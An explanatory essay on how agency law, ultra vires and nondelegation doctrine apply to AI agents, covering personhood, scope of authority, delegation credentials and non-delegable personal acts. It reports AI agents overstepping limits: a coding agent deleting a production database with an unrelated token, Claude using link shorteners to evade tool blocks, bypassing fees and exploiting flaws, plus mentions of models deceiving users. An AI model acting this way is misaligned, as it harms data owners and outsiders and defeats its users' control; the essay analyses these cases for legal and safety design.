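# Legal limits on delegating decisions to AI agents

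## What delegation means in law and where AI agents fit

Delegation means handing a task or a power to someone else, who then acts on behalf of the person delegating. A bank takes deposits through its tellers, and a shareholder who cannot attend the annual meeting signs a proxy so that someone else can vote. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a landowner who wants to sell a property, Greenacre, as soon as possible but is about to leave on a world tour. The owner signs a power of attorney, a document that authorises a real estate broker to sell the land and sign the papers. If the broker closes a sale during the tour, the owner has sold Greenacre, even if the owner has not yet heard about it.

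The same owner could now give the job to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files. People, companies and governments already give a good deal of work to such software. This may not count as delegation in law, even though the software is called an "agent". The answer draws on three bodies of law, all older than the software.

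Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. The principal (here the landowner) is the person, company or public body for whom someone acts. A legal agent (here the broker) is someone who has agreed to act for a principal under the principal's control. There is nearly always an outsider too (here the buyer), and much of agency law exists to protect outsiders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that if principals could keep the good bargains their agents struck and disown the bad ones, outsiders could never rely on an agent, and principals would lose most of the benefit of having one.

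Ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers". A company or public body has only the powers that its founding document or a statute gives it, and ultra vires doctrine deals with acts outside those powers. In 1921 an English court stopped the borough of Fulham from running a laundry service, because the statute allowed it only to provide wash-houses where residents did their own washing. Fulham's councillors could not loosen that limit themselves, whereas a landowner who sets limits on a broker can loosen them with a phone call.

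The nondelegation doctrine in United States constitutional law bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient. The Supreme Court coined that phrase in 1928. A companion rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, lets a private body help exercise federal power only under the supervision of a government agency. Both doctrines developed around people acting as officials or through commissions and trade associations, so applying them to software requires an argument.

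The Greenacre example also raises four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the owner may delegate the decision at all. An owner may delegate a land sale, but some acts are not delegable, and under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's performance of such an act does not count as performance by the principal. The second is who may be given the decision. Almost any person can be an agent, though a state may require a licensed broker. The third is how much discretion the agent may have, meaning freedom to choose among several lawful courses of action. The owner might fix the price, set a minimum, or leave both price and buyer to the broker. The fourth is what happens if the broker ignores the minimum and sells for half of it. The buyer may be able to hold the owner to the deal, the owner may decide to accept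 it anyway, or the deal may have no effect.

These questions have separate answers. An owner can delegate a land sale, which anyone may do, to a properly licensed broker and still have the land sold at a bad price because the instructions were too loose.

### Whether software can be a legal agent

All of this presupposes a delegate who can take on the job. Kleinberger warns that "Is X an agent of Y?" is nearly always an incomplete question, and that lawyers do better to ask whether X is Y's agent for the purposes of a particular consequence. In *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers brings Pip a £500 note from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. He seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money but not for receiving messages. Likewise, someone who asks whether an AI agent is a legal agent usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether a contract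 holds or who pays for a mistake. To be a legal agent for any of these purposes, though, the software must first meet the legal definition of one.

The usual American definition of agency is in section 1.01 of the Restatement, a systematic summary of case law by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Restatement is not legislation, but courts rely on it heavily. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises only between two persons, when the principal shows assent to the agent acting for them and under their control, and the agent agrees.

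Software meets the control requirement fairly well. A principal's right of control consists of being able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the arrangement, and the owner of Greenacre can do all of that with an AI agent, if only by cancelling a subscription. But other parties also control the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes how one company trains the model, a host writes standing instructions for it, a developer adds further prompts and tools, and the user then makes a request. Where they conflict, the developer's instructions override the user's for reasons of safety and security, whereas it would be strange for a human broker's employer to be able to silently overrule the client.

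Consent is harder to apply to AI agents. Desai and Riedl hold that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, and that agency law therefore does not explain why the software should act for its user at all. That is right as far as it goes, but Kleinberger explains that courts judge consent by what a reasonable person would make of someone's words and conduct. A broker who silently plants a "For Sale" sign on the land has consented. By that test, an AI agent that replies "Sure, I'll list it today" has done everything a consenting agent does, but there is nobody whose consent it could be.

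Whether an AI agent can be an agent in law therefore depends mainly on the word "person". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the official comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, under which a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A person here is someone with the legal capacity to have rights and owe obligations. This requirement matters in practice because an agent who betrays a principal owes compensation, and an agent who spends money on an authorised errand can claim it back. An AI agent cannot pay that compensation or collect that reimbursement.

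Kolt reads the words "at present" as a hint that better technology could produce a different rule, and notes that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Others have disagreed since. Matthew Scherer has argued that agency law suits intelligent systems well because it already covers agents who choose their own methods and sometimes act against instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman has replied that agency law stops being useful where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because it presumes that the system itself bears some responsibility. Kolt nonetheless finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law.

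The consensus looks sound, though "at present" may make change sound more likely than it is. The missing element is a legal status, which a program does not acquire by becoming more intelligent or better at its job.

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (in effect the chief drafter) of the Restatement, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. In her view, this is true however independently the software can operate. She also warns that applying only the parts of agency law that seem convenient for AI risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. Mik largely agrees in a review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Legislative drafters have already used the word "agent" without adopting the doctrine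 behind it. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model statute on software contracts, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts for someone without human review, a label Kleinberger calls oxymoronic.

DeMott gives imputed knowledge as an example of what follows from the label. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, the law charges a principal with notice of facts that the agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties. If a buyer's agent learns that a field floods every spring, the buyer cannot later claim not to have known. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) sets out an important exception, under which knowledge does not pass to the principal if the agent acquired it in a course of conduct entirely adverse to the principal.

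If an AI agent were a legal agent, according to Mik, the law would treat whoever developed or deployed it as knowing all the material information that the software had available, processed or inferred. If a company's purchasing software processed forty thousand supplier emails overnight, the law would treat the company as knowing about a defect mentioned in only one of them. DeMott suggests that this rule could "simplify litigation", because an outsider would not have to prove what went on inside an opaque system.

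Mik is doubtful because the doctrine was made for human knowledge, and what a neural network "knows" is spread across its numerical weights and hard to extract. It is also endlessly debatable whether software knows anything. Kolt finds the same problem in an agent's duty to tell the principal what it knows or should know, since working out what an AI agent knows is still an open scientific question.

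The doubt is strongest for whatever a model absorbed in training. Material that the software read during a job is different because a log can show that a particular email went through the system at a particular minute, and a court could treat that email like a letter in a file. The exception for adverse conduct would be hard to apply in either case, because it depends on whose interests the agent was serving, and nobody has settled what would count as an AI agent serving its own. None of this is currently law for software. If DeMott is right that an AI agent is an instrument, section 5.03 does not cover it, and her point is about what people would be asking for if they sought full agency status for AI agents.

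### Agency law as a diagnosis and as a specification

According to two lines of work from 2026, agency law is still useful even if an AI agent is not a legal agent, though they use the doctrine in rather different ways.

Kolt uses agency law as "an analytic lens" and expressly does not ask whether courts should apply it to software. Kolt's premise is that lawyers and economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another, and that AI agents reproduce many of the same problems. In Kolt's running example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn that into $1 million within months by selling things online. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, which customers it may target and with what kind of advertising, whether it may hire other agents, human or artificial, and when it should check with the user. A person given that instruction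 would have to use discretion, and so must the software. Kolt groups the problems into four: the agent has information that the principal lacks, its authority is ambiguous, its loyalty is uncertain, and it may delegate the work to others.

Kolt argues that the standard remedies for a wayward human agent, namely incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may all work badly for AI agents. A bonus might not change how software does its task. Human supervisors may be unable to follow actions that are very fast or strange, and it is unclear how anyone would fine or shame a program. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure built around loyalty to society as well as to the user, better visibility into what AI agents do, and rules that allocate liability among the people who design, operate and use them.

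Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and ask how engineers could use technical means to meet it. They find gaps in both fields. A human agent with a duty to report to the principal has ample opportunity not to, whereas a programmer can build the reporting into software. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay, become personally liable on the deal or face punitive damages, but the standard computer-science account of an agent attaches no consequences to doing so. That account also doesn't address outsiders who want to know whether there is a principal and who it is. Desai and Riedl look to software interfaces to limit what an AI agent can do, and they want developers to add the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest to their goals for training models.

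Desai and Riedl also criticize Kolt for neglecting outsiders and for offering principles too broad for anyone to implement. The complaint about breadth has some force, but the one about outsiders is only half fair. Kolt argues for wider loyalty because AI agents can harm third parties, though Kolt mostly doesn't address the narrower case of the other party to a contract. Desai and Riedl may also be too optimistic about reporting. Software has little room to disobey when the report is an automatic log entry, but it has more when the model writes its own account of what it did. Kolt cites research in which models deceived people and strategically withheld information.

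### Legal personhood

If software falls outside the definition because it is not a person, a legislature could make it a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, though they are not thought to have minds. Chopra and White concluded in 2011 that the law would need to move toward granting artificial agents personhood as they grew more independent, and a growing literature now proposes doing so.

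Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 article that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), draws on two thousand years of non-human legal persons: the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the business corporation, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and, recently, the river. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom "the law can locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent, by contrast, can act but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in the position of responsibility.

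Legal status alone would not be sufficient, because a buyer of Greenacre who won a judgment against an AI agent with no assets or officers would have nothing to collect and nobody to bring before the court. Nor is it necessary, because a court can look to the person who deployed the software to answer for the sale. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds an objection specific to agency law, which demands loyalty to a principal. An AI agent, whether or not it was a legal person, would still balance instructions from trainers, providers and users. If developers removed the competing instructions so that it served only the user, it would become an "AI henchman", willing to carry out even illegal orders.

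Desai and Riedl also worry that personhood would shield the companies behind the software. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected it. A more modest proposal, from *Agents Aren't Agents*, fits existing law best. When a company offers to act for a customer and uses AI agents to do the work, the company would be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

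### If the software is only a tool

On the view that DeMott, Mik and the Restatement share, an owner who lets an AI agent sell Greenacre has sold the land with an unusually capable instrument, much as someone might sell it by letter. Strictly speaking, the owner has not delegated anything.

An American appeals court has reasoned in a similar way in another field. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, but Perplexity's browser assistant kept shopping there for its users. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking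 Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to consider agentic AI under that statute. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally gains access without authorisation, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the user, with the assistant's help, is the person who "accesses" Amazon's computers.

The ruling concerns computer access and does not change agency law. It also depends on how the product works. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) points out that the assistant ran in a browser on the user's machine, so Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Wu adds that the judges left open whether a provider with more control might be the one accessing the servers. Many AI agents now run on their provider's computers. Wu proposes that courts instead ask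 whom the software was acting for, and treat the provider as an extension of the user until it starts using the session for its own purposes. The proposal borrows from agency law the idea that authority extends only as far as the purpose for which the principal gave it.

If courts adopt the tool view more generally, some limits on delegation will no longer apply. A legal agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent, but a subagent is by definition a person, so a broker who has software draft the listing has not appointed one. Similarly, the rule that an agent cannot perform a non-delegable act for the principal does not, on its wording, apply to a principal who performs the act with a machine. Principals would also lose a defense. The owner of Greenacre can sometimes escape a bad sale by showing that the broker had no authority to make it, but that defense is unavailable with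 a tool because there is no second actor. Mik thinks that doctrines such as apparent authority, which bind a principal whose own conduct led an outsider to believe that an agent had permission, may then be redundant because the user is liable anyway.

Other limits matter more when the decision goes to software. Some rules require a particular person, such as a trustee or an official named in a statute, to decide personally. If that person improperly passes the decision to a colleague, at least someone has considered the case, but if they pass it to a tool, nobody has considered it unless they did so themselves. Calling the software an instrument therefore does not avoid such a rule. The question becomes whether the responsible person actually decided, rather than whether they passed the decision to someone else.

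Instructions also matter more with an AI agent. The duty of loyalty fills gaps in what a principal says. Without it, according to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, principals would have to define authority in much greater detail. An owner who tells a broker to "sell Greenacre" can count on that duty to rule out a cheap sale to the broker's cousin, but an owner who gives an AI agent the same instruction has only whatever protection the wording, the settings and the provider's design provide.

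## How the scope of an AI agent's authority is set

In agency law, what an agent may do depends on the agent's actual authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act. Under section 8.09, the agent must stay within that authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A human broker told to "sell Greenacre", for example, has to work out what the owner means by that instruction. If the buyer tells the broker that the owner won't mind a lower price, that assurance doesn't widen the broker's authority, because it didn't come from the owner.

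Under Section 2.02, an agent's authority comes from the principal's express words and also includes implied authority, which covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose job is to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, though nobody mentioned gasoline, but may not sell a house. If the principal's words are ambiguous, the agent must use any meaning it knows the principal gives them. If it doesn't know the principal's meaning, it must read the words in context as a reasonable person in its position would, bearing in mind the duty to put the principal first.

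An agent's implied authority to sign a contract may not extend to every term in it. In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, which allows Adam to sign a purchase contract. But the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and has added a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that contract, because an instruction to buy books cannot reasonably be read as permission to give up a trial over something else. In *Yazedjian v ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court reached the same result for a tax and estate-planning lawyer who had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

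### Gaps in the instructions

Gaps in a principal's instructions give an agent discretion. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure that it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75, and the agent must choose between them because the instructions don't specify a carrier. Riedl and Desai think an agent that chose UPS would probably be within its authority, given recent problems with the mail, even though the Postal Service was $20 cheaper. An agent that spent $150 would probably be outside its authority and would owe the principal $50.

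Suppose a user tells an agent to arrange a delivery by ten for no more than $100, but the only courier who can meet the deadline charges $150. The user hasn't said whether the cap or the deadline matters more. A sensible human agent would phone the principal, but whether an AI agent stops to ask depends on how its developer built it. If it overspends, it has no money to repay the extra $50, so the user bears the loss unless the provider or the courier company refunds it.

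Even a simple shopping list can leave the scope of an agent's authority unclear. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They suggest that a grocery order might carry an implied instruction to get the best price, but during an outbreak of bird flu even the best price may be very high, and the agent cannot easily tell whether the user would prefer expensive eggs or none.

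Kolt's example instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform "with just a $100,000 investment" leaves much more unspecified. Buying stock and paying for advertisements seem incidental to selling online, but borrowing another $100,000 in the user's name does not, because "just" naturally reads as a limit. Posting fake customer reviews is outside the agent's authority even if it increases sales, because a principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law.

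The word "necessary" in section 2.02 is difficult to apply. A tenfold return in a few months may be impossible without staking everything on one product, and software built to reach a target could treat anything that improves the odds as necessary. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often push to an extreme something that the user cares about but forgot to mention. Section 2.02 is narrower because it ties necessity to the agent's reasonable understanding of what the principal wants, and few people who ask for a profit would want an agent to risk all their savings on a single product such as phone cases.

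Kolt notes that an agent may have a duty to seek clarification when its instructions are unclear. But answering questions takes the principal's time, and principals sometimes leave gaps deliberately because the agent knows the work better. One of Kolt's suggestions is to train "humble" AI agents, which treat the user's goals as uncertain and are therefore more likely to check. This would help with the conflict between the cap and the deadline, but the extra questions would be tiresome in a routine task such as buying groceries.

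### Whose understanding counts

Section 2.02 is hard to apply to software because it refers to what "the agent reasonably understands", and people disagree about whether an AI agent understands anything. Someone else's understanding might have to be used instead.

The user's own understanding would be the simplest substitute, but it would let users decide after a bad purchase what their instruction had meant. People who use human agents cannot do this, because an agent's authority depends on what the principal conveyed, not on what the principal privately wished. Another candidate is the developer, which knows best how the software tends to interpret instructions and writes some of the standing instructions. But the developer has probably never seen this user's request, and it may profit from a loose reading if it earns a commission on each sale.

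Comparing the AI agent to a hypothetical human agent fits the existing rule best. Section 2.02 already falls back on a reasonable person in the agent's position, so a court could ask how such a person with the same messages, files and standing rules would have read the instruction, without having to find that the software has a mind.

A court would still need to decide what "the agent's position" includes. An AI agent may have thousands of documents open when it acts, and it can do in seconds something that nobody can undo. Section 2.02 counts circumstances of which the agent has notice, so the agent's position probably includes those documents. It should also include the agent's speed, which seems to call for more care, because a reasonable person who could erase a company's records with one keystroke would double-check first.

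Under the Restatement, a program is an instrument, so section 2.02 does not apply directly to software. Applying it to AI agents is an extension by argument, but its method is still useful for recognising out-of-scope acts, meaning acts by an AI agent that its principal did not authorise, expressly or by implication.

### Access without authority

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted its live database on April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It hit a mismatch in credentials, the keys and passwords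 that programs use to identify themselves, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to show that it may use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

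This legal analysis does not come from a court ruling, but the rule is not hard to apply. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so it had no express authority to do so. Fixing a credential mismatch may have been incidental to the task, and perhaps editing a settings file was too, but a reasonable programmer would not destroy a storage volume to fix the mismatch without asking. The agent also had a standing rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. Section 2.02 does not permit reading that rule so literally that it allows deleting a Railway volume just because the deletion is not a git command, since anyone who knows that they may not overwrite the code's history unasked can work out that they may not erase the customer database.

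When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what led to an action. Even if the account is accurate, the guess would not justify the deletion, because the agent had not checked it and nobody had asked it to delete the staging volume either.

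A working token shows only that Railway's computers will carry out a command, not that Crane wanted it carried out. The token is still the best argument for authority, because programmers often expect a coding agent to use the credentials in a project, and someone who gives it free access to the files might seem to accept that it will. But Crane had never conveyed that a key for web domains could be used to delete data. Kolt cites Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, for the general point that people are able to use a delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. A house-sitter with a key, for example, could let a buyer in to collect the piano but would have no authority to sell it.

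Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens that customers could not limit to one kind of operation. Railway responded with a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, the agent had used a token scoped to the whole account, and Railway accepted that it should make the right scope easier to choose. If narrower tokens were available, PocketOS may have been careless, but being careless with a token does not give the agent permission to use it. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that it also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as its dashboard for human users already did.

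Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes smaller incidents of the same kind. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also bypassed tokens or fees that protected data, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

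The link-shortening cases are the most interesting for the law of authority. Limiting a tool in effect gives an instruction, and an office assistant who found a page blocked would know that using a shortened link to reach it was cheating. But some blocks are just faults, and an agent that treated every error message as a prohibition would get very little done. It therefore has to judge which obstacles are intentional.

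Estimates of how often AI agents exceed their instructions vary widely depending on what researchers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond a test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The UK government's AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the result is a poor guide to how agents behave on ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

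Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found only four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems and no others as serious. Because the search was for serious incidents, it does not give a rate for lesser oversteps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer to giving one. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). A company whose agents produced a million completions a month could still see nearly a hundred such attempts.

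### Writing the limits into software

Crane concluded from the deletion that standing instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits must be in the systems the agent uses. South, Marro and colleagues had already proposed something similar in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as folders, databases and websites. Conventional software can enforce resource limits reliably because it only has to check whether a resource is on a list. South and colleagues therefore recommend relying primarily on machine-readable resource limits and using plain-language instructions as additional guidance. Even if instructions hidden in a web page trick the model, it cannot open a folder that the system blocks.

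A user could paste a credit card number into the conversation and ask the agent to stay within a budget when making a booking, but whether it did so would depend on the model's reliability. South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending cap.

Most people cannot write machine-readable permissions, so South and colleagues propose having a language model translate plain-language instructions into them. In their example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the files for "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. The model turns this into a formal rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023", and the user checks the rule before approving it. Even a correct rule can go out of date. If someone adds a financial folder for 2024, the rule might not block it, even though the user's instruction covers it.

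An approval step, in which the software asks the user to confirm a risky action before taking it, covers cases that nobody listed in advance. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Somebody also has to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval, and a mistake can let the most harmful action proceed without the user being asked.

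All of these controls work between the user and the agent. A signed delegation credential also tells an outsider whom the agent is acting for and within what limits. South and colleagues base theirs on OpenID Connect, a widely used system for signing in to one website with an account from another. For the overnight document, it might work like this:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues an ID token containing information about the user.
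2. The user registers the AI agent with the same provider. The agent receives its own token, which can describe the software and its known limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets the limits: courier services only, no more than $100, valid until tomorrow morning.
4. The agent sends these credentials to UPS with its order.
5. UPS checks that the tokens are genuine and that the delegation has neither expired nor been cancelled. It then compares the order with the limits, accepts one for $95 and refuses one for $150.

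UPS now prevents the overspending that would have left a human agent owing $50. However, South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party that enforces the limits can become a critical point of failure. UPS also cannot see what the agent has bought elsewhere. Unless someone keeps a running total, the agent could order a $95 delivery from UPS and a $75 one from the Postal Service without exceeding the $100 limit at either.

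Cancelling a credential resembles withdrawing a human agent's authority. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it, whereas a cancelled token keeps working until the merchant next checks it. South and colleagues warn that skipping the full sign-in process makes it less certain that a token is still current. A merchant who relied on a cancelled token might argue that the user was bound anyway through apparent authority, because the user had made the agent look authorised.

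Credentials of this kind would have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database, because a token limited to web domains could not have deleted a storage volume. According to daily.dev, Railway now offers AI agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens with limited consent instead of long-lived tokens saved on disk.

### Agents that appoint other agents

Running the $1 million business might take more than one agent. Kolt points out that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create other agents to help it, and that AI agents might also hire people for jobs they cannot do.

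Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Agents generally may not appoint subagents, but Kolt gives two exceptions. An agent may do so if it reasonably believes, based on something the principal has conveyed, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency if it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

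A program is not a person, so the section applies to AI agents only by loose analogy. A setting that lets the user allow or forbid helper agents would be better evidence of consent than any belief attributed to the software. Emergencies that justify delegating without consent should be rare because an agent can message the user within a second, although the user may be asleep. The larger difficulty is that an AI agent cannot be held responsible for creating a careless helper, whereas a broker who appoints a careless assistant is responsible to the owner.

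Technical limits can be passed on when one AI agent delegates work to another. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on the user's restrictions. The accounting agent replies with a more precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project-management agent then approves that version, and the system logs it. If the project-management agent approves it, however, the user has not confirmed that it matches what they meant.

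*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes giving these limits a legal form. Each AI agent would be registered as a legal object tied to an identified legal person. A "smart legal instrument", which combines legal terms with code, would govern the agent, and software would check the agent's acts against those terms as it worked. The proposal's definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, including copies that an agent makes of itself. In discussing the wider risks, the paper refers to California's lawsuit over incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

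Blycha and colleagues mainly argue that present technical standards can show that a system let an agent act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway could verify Crane's token, but the token contained no record of why Crane had made it. It is uncertain whether the new instruments would do better. Blycha and colleagues list both their legislative basis and their empirical validation as open questions, and someone would still have to draft terms that anticipated what the agent might do.

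### What permissions leave out

A permission describes an act, such as opening a folder or spending up to a certain sum. Actual authority also depends on why the principal wanted the act done. If a user lets an agent read their email to find a flight confirmation, the agent can also read the messages to write personalised advertising, a misuse of confidential information that Kolt mentions. The permission allows both because the software makes the same request to the mail server.

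Riedl and Desai give an example of disloyalty that would pass every check in the courier's list. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and for $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The price is under the cap and the credential is genuine. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user of an AI agent may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

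South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal. The summary would help a merchant direct the agent to the right part of its website. But it would be a weak safeguard against a bad purchase, because the merchant would be interpreting the buyer's wishes while trying to make a sale.

The same difficulty arises with Paul's gaming books. Suppose Paul had used an AI agent with a credential limited to booksellers and a maximum price. The agent could have accepted his old enemy's contract, since the seller dealt in books and the price was within the limit. Adam had no authority to sign because of the arbitration clause, and a limit on sellers and prices would not have blocked a contract containing one.

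## Private decisions that a person must make themselves

A principal cannot delegate some decisions, however carefully they word an agent's authority. These decisions are exceptions to a broad rule that lawyers still quote as *qui facit per alium facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts themselves). *Moosajee v. Carimjee*, a case from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) reported in the New Law Reports, illustrates the rule's breadth. A statute gave widows a preferential right to apply in estate proceedings. The court held that a widow did not have to apply in person, even though the statute mentioned attorneys for executors but not for widows. It presumed that an agent could exercise a statutory right unless the statute's language or object showed that the legislature wanted the holder to act personally.

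The exception for non-delegable acts appears in section 3.04(3) of the American Law Institute's Restatement. The section does not list these acts, so they have to be identified from case law and from statutes on particular subjects. Calling an AI agent an instrument does not remove a person's duty to decide personally. The reason for each exception helps show how much assistance the person may accept.

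### Wills, weddings, votes and oaths

A landowner can have a broker sell her land but cannot have the broker choose who inherits it. *Personal Delegations* (Boni-Saenz, 2013) describes the case of Joe Garrett, who approved a will about a week before he died in 2000. He had also given his brother Larry a power of attorney. One of Garrett's daughters, who stood to inherit only 2 percent, argued that the will was invalid because Larry, not Garrett, had executed it. The Arkansas court agreed that a power of attorney could not cover a will, since only the principal can decide who gets what. It upheld the will anyway because Larry had only relayed his brother's wishes from the hospital to the lawyer.

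An AI agent that drafts a will from a user's dictated wishes is in much the same position as Larry. If the user instead tells it to "split everything fairly", the agent has to choose the shares, and the will is open to challenge unless the user reads and adopts them. The Arkansas case was about a brother, so applying its reasoning to AI agents is an argument by analogy.

The Arkansas court reasoned that the decision is "clearly personal". Boni-Saenz finds that reason unconvincing, and the law on health care supports the criticism. Every American state has a statute on health-care powers of attorney or an equivalent, and courts have let families make the deeply personal decision to withdraw life support. Divorce, by contrast, has historically been non-delegable. In *Luster v. Luster*, two daughters were guardians of their father, who had Alzheimer's disease, and they sought a divorce for him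 because they suspected that their mother was abusing him. The trial judge refused, calling the decision "intensely personal", but a Connecticut appeals court reversed. Boni-Saenz argues that courts which refuse in such cases mistake a ban on delegation for a neutral outcome, when in fact the father stays married if nobody may decide for him.

That argument is about people who can no longer decide and need a human surrogate, so it gives little support to a healthy user who would rather leave the decision to software. There is also a more practical reason than intimacy for requiring people to make their own wills, since nobody can ask the dead whether their agent followed their wishes.

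People marry by giving their consent. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity, does not permit anyone to consent to marriage, a civil partnership or sexual relations on another person's behalf. Some legal systems allow a proxy to stand in at the ceremony. *Proxy Marriages* (1957) describes *Apt v. Apt*, in which a woman living in England signed a power of attorney so that someone else could speak for her at her wedding abroad. The English courts accepted the marriage, but she had already chosen the husband, and the proxy had no discretion to choose another.

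*How to vote*, the UK government's guide, tells people who appoint a proxy to say which candidate they want. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may make the choice for a voter who lacks capacity. *Sec. 10. Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, part of an old American treatise on Chest of Books, lists voting among the duties whose delegation would let people evade a personal obligation or would encourage corruption. If citizens could sign over their votes, someone could buy votes in bulk. Shareholders may sign over their votes, presumably because a share is property that its owner can sell anyway.

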